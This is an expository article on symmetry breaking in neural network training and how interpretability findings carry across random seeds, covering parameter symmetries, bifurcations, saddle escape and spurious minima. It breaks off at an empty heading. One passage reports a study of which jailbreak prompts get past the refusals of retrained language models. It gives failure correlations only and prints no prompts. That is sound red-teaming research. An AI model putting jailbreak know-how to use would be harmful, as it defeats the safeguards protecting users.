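# Symmetry breaking in neural network training and the transfer of interpretability findings across random seeds

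## Random seeds, equivalent solutions and what transfer means

Symmetry breaking occurs when a neural network in training moves from a state that favors none of several possible solutions to one particular solution. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on example data. Many different settings of the weights reach about the same loss, so two networks with the same design and training data can perform similarly but differ internally.

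The difference matters in practice when people draw conclusions from a single trained model. Suppose a researcher finds the parts of a language model that let it repeat a phrase from earlier in a text, and a tester clears the same model for release. The developer then trains the model again. Only some of the researcher's and tester's conclusions will hold for the new model. Which ones hold depends on what changed between the two training runs and on how strong a claim each one is.

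### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A run is one complete training of a model, and a retrain is a new run with the same architecture, data and procedure, usually with a new seed. In most runs, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list other uses, including random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

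The training code determines which sources of randomness a seed controls. In the pipeline for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights but not the order of the data. All three seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order, and the spread between them reflected initial weights alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the two sources separately for language models with 300 million parameters. Across five runs each, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to rank the sources, but either one alone produced most of the spread seen when both varied.

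Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different results. Computers round the result of every addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and for speed they often let the order vary between runs, which the seed does not control. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, does not guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware platforms, even with identical seeds. Developers can remove the variation in order only where the software allows it, and doing so has usually made training slower. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic version of one common attention routine loses up to 37.9% of its throughput in the backward pass, the step that computes how the weights should change. Newer routines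 are reducing this slowdown. With those in *FoldAttention* (2026), a training step for a one-billion-parameter model takes within 0.5% of the nondeterministic time.

Training amplifies rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness and counted how often pairs of trained models disagreed on a test image. The pairs disagreed on 10.7% of images when they started from different initial weights, and on 10.5% when every seed was fixed and only low-level GPU noise remained. Summers and Dinneen then removed all randomness and changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered copy had 41.27% accuracy and the original had 30.85%. Both ended near 90%, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new initialization.

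Language models show the same effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice with the same seed. The models all received the same safety training and were tested on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The study measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models are weak on the same prompts. Models from different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from separate runs of the same seed correlated only slightly higher, at 0.844. Sharing a seed therefore did little to make two models fail on the same prompts, though the size of the gap could differ elsewhere because only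 one original run was repeated.

A model can be "retrained" at either of two stages. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune or post-train it on a smaller set of examples of desired behavior. Either stage can be rerun with a new seed. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the post-training seed set only the order of the examples, and two models with the same pretrained model but different post-training seeds correlated at 0.985. Such models begin fine-tuning from identical weights and mostly keep the internal numbering they started with. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, matched the internal coordinates of models descended from a common pretrained model and found that 96.2% to 100% of the coordinates had kept their inherited positions. A new fine-tuning seed is therefore a much easier test of a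 finding than a new pretraining run.

### Why many settings of the weights are equally good

Part of the multiplicity is exact and follows from the design of the network. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into m numbers, g applies the same nonlinear function to each of them, and W₂ combines the results. Unit by unit, this is the sum

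f(x) = a₁ g(w₁·x) + a₂ g(w₂·x) + … + aₘ g(wₘ·x),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j and aⱼ its outgoing weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap units 1 and 2 together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and every output stays the same, although the matrices now contain different numbers in different places. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this for any reordering, with P as the matrix that carries it out:

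W₂Pᵀ g(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP g(W₁x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

The first step works because g acts on each unit separately, and the second because PᵀP is the identity. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. If all m units have distinct weights, they can be ordered in m! ways, so ten units give 3,628,800 weight settings that compute the same function. Each additional hidden layer multiplies this count by the factorial of its number of units.

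Ordinary training does not favor any one of these copies. As Bürgin and colleagues point out, the usual random initializations make every ordering equally likely, and reordering the starting weights reorders the final weights of gradient training in the same way. Separate runs therefore end at different copies. How a run arrives at one copy is a question for bifurcation theory, which studies how a system's resting states change in number or stability as a parameter varies.

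Other symmetries depend on the function g. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), and for any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the output unchanged. Since c can take any positive value, this symmetry gives a continuous curve of equivalent settings, whereas reordering units gives separate points. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more symmetries. For a tanh unit, flipping the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, and the attention heads of a transformer can swap places within their layer.

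Transformers also have a symmetry that runs through the whole network. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model keeps a vector of d numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small network much like f above, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

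Now rotate the stream, by multiplying it everywhere by an orthogonal matrix Q. If every weight matrix that reads from the stream first undoes Q, and every matrix that writes to it applies Q, each layer computes exactly what it computed before. Ashkboos and colleagues proved this in 2024, and *QuaRot* (2024) gives a sketch of the argument. The result holds under conditions:

- The same Q must apply to the input embeddings, all layers and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) spells out. A separate rotation for each layer would break the sums.
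- The normalization step before each layer must not notice the rotation. RMSNorm, the version in many recent models, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation leaves alone. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Someone must first fold the gains into the neighbouring weights.
- The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, singles out one direction in the space. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm, after which rotation works again.

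Without these rewritings, much less freedom remains. Sweeney proves that if an RMSNorm transformer keeps its gains, and no two coordinates share the same gains throughout, the coordinates can only be reordered and have their signs flipped, which still gives 2ᵈ·d! copies for d coordinates. With LayerNorm left unchanged, they can only be reordered and have all their signs flipped together. In numerical tests consistent with these results, permitted relabellings changed the outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, while separate sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by more than 100.

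### Three ways in which two runs can differ

Two runs may produce symmetry copies, which give the same output on every input. They may instead produce models that use different mechanisms but give the same outputs on the data. Or the models may match on the data but behave differently on other inputs (off-data disagreement).

A network of ReLU units can return the larger of two numbers, a and b, in different ways. One solution takes a and adds the amount, if any, by which b exceeds it. Another takes the average of a and b and adds half the distance between them. Both are correct for every pair, and each needs at most four hidden units. They are inequivalent solutions because no reordering or rescaling of the units turns one into the other, and neither does swapping a and b, which is a task symmetry (a relabelling of inputs and outputs that leaves the task unchanged). The same intervention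 can therefore have different effects. If a researcher switches off the unit in each network that computes how far b exceeds a, then for a = 2 and b = 5 the first network returns 2 and the second returns 3.5.

Now suppose b was the larger number in every training example. A network that copies b fits this data perfectly, and no test drawn from the same data will reveal the error. But given a = 5 and b = 2, it returns 2 instead of 5.

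If two networks disagree on inputs outside the data, their mechanisms must differ in some way. Networks with different mechanisms can still give the same outputs, but whether they can do so on every input depends on the architecture. Zhao and colleagues report theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must be identical up to reordering and sign flips of their hidden units. Under those conditions, any other difference changes the output on some input. ReLU networks have no such general guarantee.

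Off-data disagreement can be expected in practice because training data and the activations it produces tend to occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Bürgin and colleagues note that weights can then change in ways that hardly affect a network's outputs on the inputs it receives but greatly alter them on others. The jailbreak results are consistent with this. Symmetry copies would be weak on exactly the same prompts, so a correlation of 0.814 shows that those models were not just copies of one another, but not how much of their internal machinery they shared. To find out, researchers fit an alignment map (a permutation, rotation or other map that matches one model's internal coordinates to another's) and examine what remains different. Some also check for linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between two sets of weights.

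### The tools, and what can be asked to transfer

Most interpretability work describes a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) also requires that the direction have a causal effect on what the model does. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an induction circuit, for example, one attention head attends to the preceding token, and a second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

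Studies in this area often use three tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the grammatical role of a word, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

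All of these are tied to the coordinates of the model they came from. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 in one model can be coordinate 203 with its sign flipped in another model that computes the same function. When Sweeney relabelled models in this way and transformed the steering vectors to match, steering worked as before to within one part in ten thousand. But the lists of the ten most important coordinates, compared by number, no longer overlapped. Relabelling can therefore invalidate a claim about a numbered neuron without invalidating a claim about a direction.

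Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers should say in which respect they expect a finding to carry over, and proposes function, position, timing in training, relations between components, and location in weight space. For retrained models, six targets cover most of what people want to know:

| What may transfer | A claim of this kind | What would undo it |
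|---|---|---|
| Position | Head 1 in layer 3 attends to the preceding token | Any reordering of heads, even between symmetry copies |
| Feature | The model has a direction for French text | A retrain that represents the property differently or not at all |
| Algorithm | The model finds the larger number by way of the average | A different mechanism, even with identical outputs |
| Developmental order | Heads that attend to the preceding token appear before some other ability | A different path through training |
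| Behaviour | The model refuses this particular request | Off-data disagreement |
| Failure rate | The model fails to refuse 3% of harmful requests | A change in the total, whichever requests make it up |

A finding can transfer across seeds in one respect but not in another, even within a single experiment. Trott followed attention heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of Pythia, a public family of language models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes. The heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Reordering can only move heads within a layer, so it can't explain this difference. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what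 they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they do the same job in every run.

Similarly, two models may fail equally often but on different requests. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained on 25 different selections of data. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often a model failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the share for data could be anywhere between 12% and 70%. But the pretraining run mattered far more than the data for which prompts a model failed on.

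## How a training run settles on one of several solutions

A training run breaks the symmetry between equally good solutions when small differences in the starting weights grow until the network is close to just one solution. A network with only two weights goes through this process and is simple enough to solve exactly.

### A network with two weights

Take the network f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input first by a weight a and then by a weight b. The task is to copy the input, so the target is y = x. If the squared inputs average 1, the loss is

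L = ½(1 − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

The first term measures the error and is zero when ab = 1. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Reversing the sign of both weights leaves ab unchanged, so the network has a parameter symmetry.

When the steps of training are very small, gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss, approaches a smooth motion called gradient flow, in which the time t is the number of steps multiplied by their size:

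da/dt = b(1 − ab) − λa

db/dt = a(1 − ab) − λb

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Writing u for their common value gives

du/dt = (1 − λ)u − u³.

This is the normal form of the pitchfork bifurcation, meaning the simplest equation that shows it. A resting state is a value of u at which du/dt = 0. For λ above 1, the only resting state is u = 0, and every run ends there because the penalty outweighs anything the network could gain by learning. For λ below 1, zero is still a resting state but is unstable, so a small positive u grows and a small negative u becomes more negative. Two stable resting states appear at u = ±√(1 − λ). On a graph of the resting states against λ, one line splits into three, like the prongs of a fork.

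With λ = 0.1, the two minima lie at u = 0.949 and u = −0.949 and are symmetry copies of one another. In both cases ab = 0.9, so both networks compute 0.9x, which is a little short of the target because of weight decay.

The sign of the start determines which copy a run reaches. This is also true when a and b start unequal, because adding the two equations gives

d(a + b)/dt = (a + b)(1 − λ − ab).

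The sum a + b changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it cannot cross zero. A run that starts at a = 0.02 and b = −0.01 has a positive sum and ends with both weights at 0.949. If both initial weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, half of all seeds lead to each minimum.

The equation also gives the timing. Starting from u₀, the product u² reaches half its final value at

t = ln((1 − λ)/u₀² − 1) / (2(1 − λ)).

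With λ = 0.1, this is about 5.1 for a starting value of 0.01 and about 10.2 for a starting value of 0.0001. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 2.4 in both cases, so a smaller starting value delays the rise without slowing it. The formula depends on u₀ only through u₀², so starting values of 0.01 and −0.01 produce identical loss curves, and nobody could tell from the loss which minimum a run was approaching.

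### How a small bias changes the choice

Now add a small constant h to the equation:

du/dt = (1 − λ)u − u³ + h.

A term like this arises if weight decay pulls both weights toward a small value c instead of zero, which gives h = λc. With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the unstable resting state moves from 0 to about −0.011, so a run that starts at u = −0.01 is now above it and ends at the positive minimum.

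When a run starts at a negative u₀ close to zero, a positive bias h overrides it if h is larger than about (1 − λ)|u₀|, so a smaller bias can determine the outcome when runs start closer to zero. If starting values across seeds are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 54% of runs end at the positive minimum with h = 0.001, and about 87% do with h = 0.01.

The training data cannot supply h in this network, because flipping both signs leaves the output unchanged on every dataset. h has to come from something that acts directly on the weights, such as the architecture, the initialization or the penalty. Data can supply h when the solutions compute different functions. For example, if two cues predict a label equally well and a network can learn to rely on either, a few extra examples in which only the first cue is right would act like a positive h.

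The bias also moves the two minima to 0.954 and −0.943, so they compute slightly different functions, about 0.91x and 0.89x. As λ slowly decreases from above 1, the single resting state moves smoothly toward the positive minimum without splitting. The negative minimum appears separately, together with an unstable state, when λ falls below about 0.912. A system with even a slight asymmetry can therefore go from no solution to one particular solution without the options ever being equal.

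### Bifurcation and saddle escape

In the two-weight network, a bifurcation occurs when λ crosses 1, because the number and stability of the resting states change there. No bifurcation occurs during an ordinary run with λ fixed at 0.1. The same three resting states exist throughout, and the run moves away from the one at a = b = 0. Near that point, the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b, so the point is a saddle, and leaving it is called saddle escape.

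A sudden change during training at fixed settings is usually more accurately called a saddle escape, although people often call any sudden change a bifurcation. Starting from smaller weights delays a saddle escape. A bifurcation requires a setting to cross a threshold, so longer training at the same setting will not produce one. A run can include a bifurcation if its schedule changes the weight decay, learning rate or data mix. For example, if λ falls from 1.5 to 0.1 during training, the origin turns from a minimum into a saddle partway through.

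Both can cause a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes, so a flat loss curve alone is not enough to tell which of the two is responsible. At λ = 1 the equation is du/dt = −u³, and u takes 4,950 units of time to shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. At λ = 1.1 the same decrease takes only about 23. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) derives the same slowdown for larger networks near a bifurcation.

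### Plateaus and stepwise learning

Larger networks can pass through several saddles in turn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices without any nonlinear function in between. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. For suitable starting weights, each mode follows its own copy of the two-weight equations, with no weight decay and with s in place of 1:

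da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

The network learns stronger modes sooner. If ab starts at one millionth and a = b, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final values at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss therefore falls in steps with flat stretches between them. Points where the network has learned only some of the modes it has room for are saddles, and every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

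Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of 32 items arranged in a tree of categories. It closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights, and a network with tanh units behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

Weight decay gives each mode its own pitchfork bifurcation. On the line a = b = u, the equation becomes du/dt = (s − λ)u − u³, so the network learns a mode only if its strength s is greater than the weight decay λ. With λ = 1.5, it would learn the modes of strength 4 and 2 but never the third. If the third mode's strength in the data rose above 1.5, the mode would become learnable through a true bifurcation.

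In this model, the data determine how strong each mode is and so, in most cases, the order in which the network learns the modes. The seed determines which directions in the hidden layer represent them, and any set of perpendicular directions works equally well. Two runs would therefore usually learn the same modes in the same order but represent them along different directions. The seed can still reverse the order when two modes are almost equally strong. Modes of strength 1.05 and 1 reach their halfway points at 6.6 and 6.9 if both start at one millionth. If the stronger one starts ten times smaller, it reaches its halfway point at 7.7 and comes second. Trott observed that attention heads of one type appear at about the same training step in every seed, but not always in the same layer. This resembles the usual case, in which only the directions differ, although a transformer is far from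 linear.

The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, in which r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The time to escape the plateau does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. This is because each layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others. With two small layers this gives exponential growth, but with three, each small layer's growth rate is proportional to the product of two small numbers, so growth is much slower at first. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the escape time for two small layers and multiplies it by about 100 for three.

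Their analysis also limits how far the staircase picture applies. When the target combined several nonlinear features, the features all grew together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and input data, rather than the network escaping once for each feature. The theory assumes that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, since otherwise nothing drives the first escape.

Similar stages occur in attention. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes the training of a simplified attention model as passing near a series of saddles. Near each saddle, stable directions keep the weights close to a simple structure, while their component along an unstable direction slowly grows until it dominates. During the first stage, which lasts about log(1/ε), the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, stay near their small starting size, while two other weight matrices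 take on a simple form.

The saddles often come from the network's symmetries. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) recounts that earlier researchers traced plateaus to regions of weight space created by symmetries and redundant parameters. For example, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so gradient descent alone cannot separate them, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. If the units start nearly identical, the difference between them can take a long time to grow.

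### When training restores a symmetry

Training can also move toward a symmetric state. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proved a general theorem about this for mirror symmetries, in which the loss is the same at a point in weight space and at its reflection. The two-weight network has a mirror symmetry because reflecting the point (a, b) in the line a + b = 0 gives (−b, −a), which has the same product. That line is the mirror, the set of points that the reflection leaves in place.

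For any twice-differentiable loss with a mirror symmetry, the theorem establishes two things that matter here:

- On the mirror, the gradient never points away from it, so a run of gradient descent that starts on the mirror stays there, even if it uses random batches of data.
- If weight decay is strong enough, every minimum lies on the mirror (given a mild condition on the curvature of the loss).

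The second result follows because the loss and the weight-decay penalty both change in proportion to s² at a small distance s from the mirror. The loss has no linear term because it is the same on both sides. The term with the larger coefficient determines whether the mirror attracts or repels, so a finite amount of weight decay is enough to reverse the outcome. In the two-weight network, this happens at λ = 1, the pitchfork threshold.

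Other symmetries have different mirrors. If the symmetry swaps two hidden units, the mirror is the set of weights for which the units are identical, so strong weight decay tends to make them copies of each other. If it rescales a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, both sets of weights go to zero and the unit drops out. Rotation symmetries lead to low-rank matrices, which use fewer independent directions than they could.

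Noise from random batches can have the same effect without weight decay. Near u = 0 in the two-weight network, one training example with input x and a noisy label y multiplies u by about 1 + ηxy, where η is the learning rate. Suppose xy equals 3 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half. The average is positive, so gradient descent on the full dataset always moves u away from zero. With single examples and η = 0.1, the two multipliers are 1.3 and 0.9. Their product is 1.17, so u grows over a typical pair of steps. With η = 0.8, the multipliers are 3.4 and 0.2, their product is 0.68, and u typically shrinks to zero. According to Ziyin's general condition, the symmetric state attracts the run when the average logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value is negative.

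In Ziyin's experiments, the image classifier ResNet18 formed blocks of hidden units with nearly identical activity when trained with weight decay, and such blocks were rare without it. In a matrix factorization task, noisy training led to low-rank solutions, and the tendency disappeared when a change to the architecture removed the rotation symmetry. The second experiment is stronger evidence that the symmetry was responsible, because it removed the proposed cause.

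These results are an exception to the rule that the starting weights determine the branch. If weight decay or noise brings a run onto the mirror, there are no longer two branches, so different seeds end in the same state in that respect. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) similarly distinguishes smooth gradient flow, which may preserve the influence of the starting weights, from noisy training with finite steps, which can erase or rearrange part of it.

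Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that jumps between more and less symmetric states dominate neural network training. In a small network whose units started nearly identical, the loss fell fastest when pairs of units separated. Saddle escape would produce this pattern, but the result does not show that the same holds in large models. Ziyin and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and acknowledge that symmetry often acts only in combination with weight decay or noise, and that some of the same phenomena can occur without symmetry.

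### Many directions at once

The two-weight network can leave the symmetric state in only one direction. A network with m identical hidden units has many more, because the units can separate from one another in m − 1 independent ways. Permutation symmetry makes the curvature of the loss the same in all these directions, so they tend to become unstable together.

This obstructs the standard method for simplifying a bifurcation, Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction. The method applies at a resting state where the curvature is zero in exactly one direction. It solves for the other directions in terms of that one, which reduces a problem with thousands of weights to one equation in one unknown. If the original resting state persists on both sides of the threshold, the equation typically describes a transcritical bifurcation, in which two lines of resting states cross and exchange stability. If the equation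 also keeps the same form when the unknown changes sign, it describes a pitchfork.

Alexander applied the method to two-layer networks, varying the activation function (1 − p)z + p·tanh(z) from linear at p = 0 to fully nonlinear at p = 1. When all hidden units are identical, the method fails at p = 0 because the loss is already flat in at least m − 1 directions. The units' incoming weights can change in opposite ways along these directions without changing the network's output. The published proof is inconsistent here, because it later assigns positive curvature to some of these directions, but the flatness follows directly from the unchanged output. The flatness is not purely an effect of symmetry, since a second result, which Alexander checked in the proof assistant Lean, shows that a linear network with d inputs has (m − 1)d flat directions in its first layer even when its output weights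 all differ.

Adding weight decay removes the flat directions, and unequal output weights break the permutation symmetry. In a network with ten hidden units and both changes, the curvature reached zero in a single direction at p ≈ 0.72. The bifurcation was almost a pitchfork because tanh is an odd function. It came later in wider networks and did not occur in those with 20 or more hidden units. Since p stays fixed during a training run, this analysis describes how the set of solutions depends on the network's design, not what happens over the course of training.

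### Solutions that no symmetry connects

The branches described so far have mostly been copies of one another, but Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field studied a case in which they are not. Their network has d inputs and d hidden ReLU units, and it learns to compute max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d), the sum of the positive inputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed. In the best solution, each unit has weight 1 on a different input and 0 on the rest, so the weight matrix is the identity or a reordering of it. Relabelling the inputs and the units in the same way leaves the identity matrix unchanged, and there are d! such relabellings. Mathematicians call the set of relabellings that leave a solution unchanged its isotropy group, which is larger for more symmetric solutions.

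The loss also has spurious minima, which are lower than everything around them but not the lowest overall. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, found that these keep as much of the best solution's symmetry as possible. They trained networks with 20 inputs from 100 random starts. In the resulting weight matrices, the units and inputs fell into two sets, for example 19 that were alike and one exception, and any relabelling within a set left the matrix unchanged. These minima break as little symmetry as possible in the sense that no other group of relabellings lies between this one and the group of all 20! relabellings. When they made the target less symmetric, the solutions changed to match.

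They could not prove why this happens. The pattern disappeared when they shifted the inputs from zero-centred to all positive, and in networks with four to six layers it appeared only in the lowest layers.

The solution with one exception works in an unexpected way. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, give formulas for its weights. For large d, each of the first d − 1 units reads its own input with a weight near 1, as in the best solution, and also reads the last input with a small weight of about 2/d. The last unit reads its input with a weight near −1, so it responds when x_d is negative instead of positive. The network still comes close to the right answer because

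max(0, x_d) = max(0, −x_d) + x_d.

The last unit supplies the first term, and the other units together supply the second. About half of these other units are active at any time, so about d/2 units, each with a weight of 2/d, contribute roughly x_d in total.

The two solutions therefore use different mechanisms to compute almost the same function. The second has a loss of about 0.297/d, or 0.015 when d = 20, compared with an average of more than 7 before training. But the two networks can disagree on unusual inputs. If the first 19 values are −1 and the last is 1, the correct answer is 1, but the second network returns 0 because all the units that should supply x_d are switched off. Fewer than one in 500,000 random inputs have 19 negative values followed by any last value, so an ordinary test would almost never reveal the difference.

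This minimum comes in d · d! versions. The factor d! counts the orderings of the hidden units, which are symmetry copies. The factor d counts the choices of which input is treated unusually. Versions that differ in this choice are related only by a task symmetry, and they fail on different inputs. The seed can therefore determine both the harmless ordering of the units and which inputs the network fails on.

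Arjevani and Field (2020) showed in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* that the loss at some spurious minima approaches a positive constant as the network grows. In experiments with a standard initialization, training did not find these worse minima, for reasons that are still unknown.

To find where such minima come from, the two mathematicians used equivariant bifurcation theory, which studies how the solutions of a symmetric system change as a parameter varies. Because of symmetry, the weight matrix in the example above contains only five distinct numbers, whatever the value of d. They could therefore treat d as continuous and follow the solution as d varied. The solution is a saddle for small d and becomes a minimum at d ≈ 5.71. A real network has a whole number of inputs, so the alternative solution first becomes a minimum with six inputs.

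Adding hidden units reverses the process. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that this solution is still a minimum with one extra unit, provided d is large enough, but becomes a saddle with two. In the directions that become unstable, the smallest curvature falls from 0.091 to 0.023 with the first extra unit and is negative with the second. Training can then escape the solution, although its loss has hardly changed. These changes in stability are true bifurcations, with the number of inputs or units as the parameter, and they persist if the target is slightly asymmetric.

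Fewer runs should reach the minimum even before it disappears. As the threshold approaches, many saddles close in on the minimum from all sides, and the set of starting points that lead to it shrinks rapidly. Consistent with this, gradient descent finds the minimum much less often in experiments with one extra unit, at least for small d. In this model, then, the outcome depends less on the seed when the network is slightly wider. This may not hold for every alternative solution, because less symmetric minima can require more extra units.

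### What the theory covers

Of these theorems, only Ziyin's applies to a full-size transformer. It requires a smooth loss with a mirror symmetry, and transformers with smooth activation functions have many such symmetries. In an attention head, for instance, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse does not change where the head attends. But the theorem only guarantees that some amount of weight decay is enough, and developers may use less. They also commonly train transformers with AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the result about minima does not directly apply.

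The other theorems do not cover realistic transformers. Saxe and colleagues assume linear networks, and Rawal and DeWeese assume fully connected ones with a single output. *Focus and Dilution* includes attention, but only in a simplified model with small starting weights. Alexander studies a two-layer network with fixed output weights, and Arjevani and Field study a two-layer network with normally distributed inputs and a known target. None of this work counts the inequivalent solutions available to a transformer or predicts what share of seeds would reach each one.

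The positive and negative minima of the two-weight network cause little trouble for reusing a finding, because symmetry copies differ only in their coordinates. Solutions that no parameter symmetry connects can differ in mechanism. In one solution of the ReLU example, each unit detects when its own input is positive, but in the other solution one unit does not. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger networks also reach solutions with different mechanisms, and researchers often study this in small networks trained on modular addition.

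## The view that separate runs learn the same features and circuits

Under the universality hypothesis, separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, and differ by chance only in details such as which unit or layer holds them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image classifiers: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this and their two other claims about neural networks deliberately speculative, and compared the three to the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

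Olah and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from two kinds of unit. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. Both appeared in four image classifiers with different architectures. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They said a proper test would first have to show that the same features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs but detect different features. The test would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features.

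The hypothesis has remained central to the field. A recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still calls it a fundamental premise.

### Why the same solutions should recur

The main argument for universality is that every run shares the same data, objective and architecture, so the same intermediate computations lower the loss. For example, text often repeats itself, so an induction circuit lowers a language model's loss whatever the seed. The architecture also limits how the circuit can be built, because the head that finds the token to copy usually depends on a head in an earlier layer. Training therefore tends to produce some version of this circuit in every run, though the heads that implement it vary by chance.

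This argument holds exactly for deep linear networks, where the seed mostly affects only which directions represent what the network learns. But the argument is not a proof, because Arjevani and Field's ReLU networks have minima that work in different ways even with the same data, objective and architecture.

Researchers widely accept that the first layer of an image model learns Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a particular width and angle. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for separate runs to learn the same features there and form the same connections between them. The argument is weaker for deeper layers, because the first layer works directly on pixels and later layers have more ways to combine their inputs.

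Models from different developers provide some support for this view. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at a model's input. These contain periodic components, such as one that repeats every ten numbers, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) attributes such similarities to shared constraints from data and tokenization, much as vertebrates and cephalopods evolved eyes independently. Neither result isolates the effect of the seed, but models from different families also start from different random weights, so shared starting weights cannot explain the match.

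The argument applies better to some circuits than to others. Trott suggests looking for functions that operate directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next one, as induction does. A computation that matters for only a few training examples changes the loss very little, so there is less pressure to learn it in one particular way.

### What universality would make possible

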